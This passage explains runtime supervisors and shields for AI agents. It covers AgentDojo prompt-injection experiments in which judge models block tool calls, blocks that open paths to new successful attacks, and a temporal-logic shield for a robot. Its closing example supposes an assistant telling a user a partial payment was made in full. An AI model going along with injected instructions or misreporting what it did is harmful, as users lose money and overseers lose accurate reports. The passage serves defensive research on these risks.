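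A supervisor present during training can also affect what the agent learns. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of an agent on a four-by-four grid that may move right only after two consecutive moves up. The agent can never try moving right in the two lower rows, so it may miss the best route. A ban on two consecutive moves right does not have this effect, because the agent can still try every move in every square if it arrives by a suitable path.

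### Why unsupervised tests do not reveal the cost

Recording the agent without a supervisor and running the judge on the recordings is not enough, in general, to predict how much useful behaviour will be lost under supervision. Ray proves this with two systems that take two steps each.

In both systems, the first proposal is a violation with probability q, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the supervisor allows the first proposal, the second is always compliant. The two systems therefore behave identically without supervision, and their judges are equally good. They differ only after a block, when system A proposes something compliant and system B proposes a new violation with probability p.

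Suppose the supervisor must never let a violation through. It has to block the first proposal in both systems, because the judge's score doesn't indicate whether that proposal complies. In system A it can allow the second, so it blocks 1 − q compliant actions on average. In system B it has to block the second as well, so the average is (1 − q) + (1 − p). If q and p are both 0.2, the averages are 0.8 in A and 1.6 in B. Both systems produce the same unsupervised recordings and judge scores, so no analysis of that data can determine which average applies.

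A linear program can find the best supervisor if the builder has a complete finite model of how the agent responds to blocks. In Ray's example, the agent's first proposal looks suspicious 40% of the time. It is a violation 80% of the time when it looks suspicious and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Allowing it ends the episode. Blocking it leads to a second proposal, which always gets the same low score but is a violation 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious and 2% of the time if it didn't.

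With a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, a fixed threshold blocks an average of 1.137 compliant proposals per episode. A supervisor that stores the first score blocks 0.551, because it can treat a retry after a suspicious proposal differently from other retries. Calibrating a threshold on known violations can limit the risk, but it cannot find this supervisor that blocks fewer compliant proposals.

### What happened when Ray reran the agent

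Without such a model, the builder has to run the agent with the supervisor in place, as Ray did in the earlier 949 episodes. A 7-billion-parameter agent worked on four groups of AgentDojo tasks, with the same combinations of user task and attack each time. Every episode contained an injected instruction. The table compares the agent alone with the agent supervised by a 3-billion-parameter judge.

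| Tasks | Episodes | Calls blocked | Successful attacks, without and with the judge | Tasks completed, without and with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 91% | 8.3%, 0% | 38.2%, 37.5% |
| Slack, a messaging service | 105 | 60% | 23.8%, 2.9% | 21.9%, 16.2% |
| Travel | 140 | 62% | 5.7%, 0.7% | 10.7%, 6.4% |
| Office work | 560 | 85% | 0%, 0% | 26.4%, 16.3% |
| All | 949 | 78% | 4.7%, 0.4% | 25.4%, 18.0% |

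The judge reduced the number of successful attacks by 41, but the agent also completed about 70 fewer tasks. In the office tasks, no attack had succeeded even without the judge, so the agent completed fewer of them with no measured gain in protection. The share of blocked calls was also a poor predictor of how many tasks were lost. The judge blocked slightly more calls in banking than in office work, but the agent completed almost as many banking tasks as it did without the judge. Attacks would be rarer in ordinary use than in this test, but the judge might block harmless calls just as often.

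A 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold blocked 12% of calls. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, which could be due to chance, and task success fell from 25.4% to 24.3%. The judge may have reduced task success more in the Slack tasks, where it blocked 35% of calls and task success fell from 21.9% to 12.4%, but there were only 105 episodes and the confidence intervals overlap. The two judges used different thresholds, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of judge size.

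Ray then reran the 389 episodes outside office work and compared each episode's outcome with and without supervision. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without supervision and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so new attacks cancelled most of the benefit. Ray's explanation is that a block can send the agent down a different path, where another attack succeeds. Some of these cases may be random variation, because the unsupervised agent suffered 45 successful attacks in these tasks the first time and 38 the second. Either way, a builder who only checked whether the judge flagged the original attacks would have missed the new ones.

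Accuracy on fixed examples did not ensure good results on the banking and Slack tasks. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in Ray's calibration tests, did not significantly reduce successful attacks on these tasks at any of three thresholds. At the lowest threshold, it blocked 35% of banking calls. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, while task success fell from 41% to 33%.

### Replacing an action instead of blocking it

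A supervisor can avoid retries if it may replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Such a program is called a shield, and unlike a pure supervisor, it chooses actions itself. Under Ray's theorem on irreversible calls, replacement adds no enforceable policies, but it can reduce the loss of useful behaviour. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of compliant actions, and the shield has a safe replacement for each that loses at most a fifth of its value. The average loss then falls from 10% to at most 2%. This bound is not guaranteed if no suitable replacement exists.

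Replacement suits machines that must keep acting. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) describes a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes a new command every 20 milliseconds. A person or a planning model gives an instruction in ordinary language, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates it into 17 bits that set the robot's foot contacts, gait, speed, turning and posture. Another 20 bits describe conditions such as the terrain, slope, distance to obstacles and battery level.

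The designers write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, the rules forbid the robot to exceed a speed of 3 on slippery ground or to gallop on steep slopes. Software then treats the problem as a game between the environment and the shield. At each step the environment can produce any sensor reading that the designers have declared possible, and the shield must respond with an action that keeps the rules satisfiable whatever comes next. If the shield can always win, the software produces a finite-state machine and a function that supplies a permitted action for each situation. Otherwise, the designers have to change the rules or their assumptions about the environment.

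This calculation can take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but it happens before the robot starts. While the robot is running, the shield looks up whether each proposed action is safe and replaces only the unsafe ones.

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four simulated versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each. The unshielded robots broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the instructions and 560 times when a planning model did, while the shielded robots never broke them. The shield took 0.095 milliseconds per step on average. The reported time for the language model, 3.6 milliseconds, is far shorter than a model of that size normally needs, so a real robot might exceed the 20-millisecond limit even though the shield is fast.

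The effect on usefulness is less clear, because the test results do not include how many tasks the robots completed. When people gave strange instructions, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield changed about 7% of commands and the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. Slower movement may be the right response to a strange instruction, but it would make the robot less useful on an ordinary delivery. Explaining each correction to the planning model reduced repeated unsafe proposals by about 59%.

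The synthesis method requires only that the replacement action be permitted, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it is the permitted action closest to what the user wanted. The proof also assumes that the sensor readings are accurate. If the robot mistakes ice for dry ground, the shield may approve or choose a dangerous speed. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise among the problems they still have to address before using a physical robot.

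For the email and payments assistant, a wrong replacement can be worse than a wrong block. Suppose the assistant proposes a transfer of 600 euros when only 400 remain under the recipient's cap. A shield could send 400 instead, which obeys the cap but pays part of an invoice that the user may have wanted to pay in full or not at all. If the shield does not report the change, the assistant may tell the user that it has paid the whole amount. Blocking the transfer and suggesting 400 requires another model call, but lets the assistant ask the user before any money moves.
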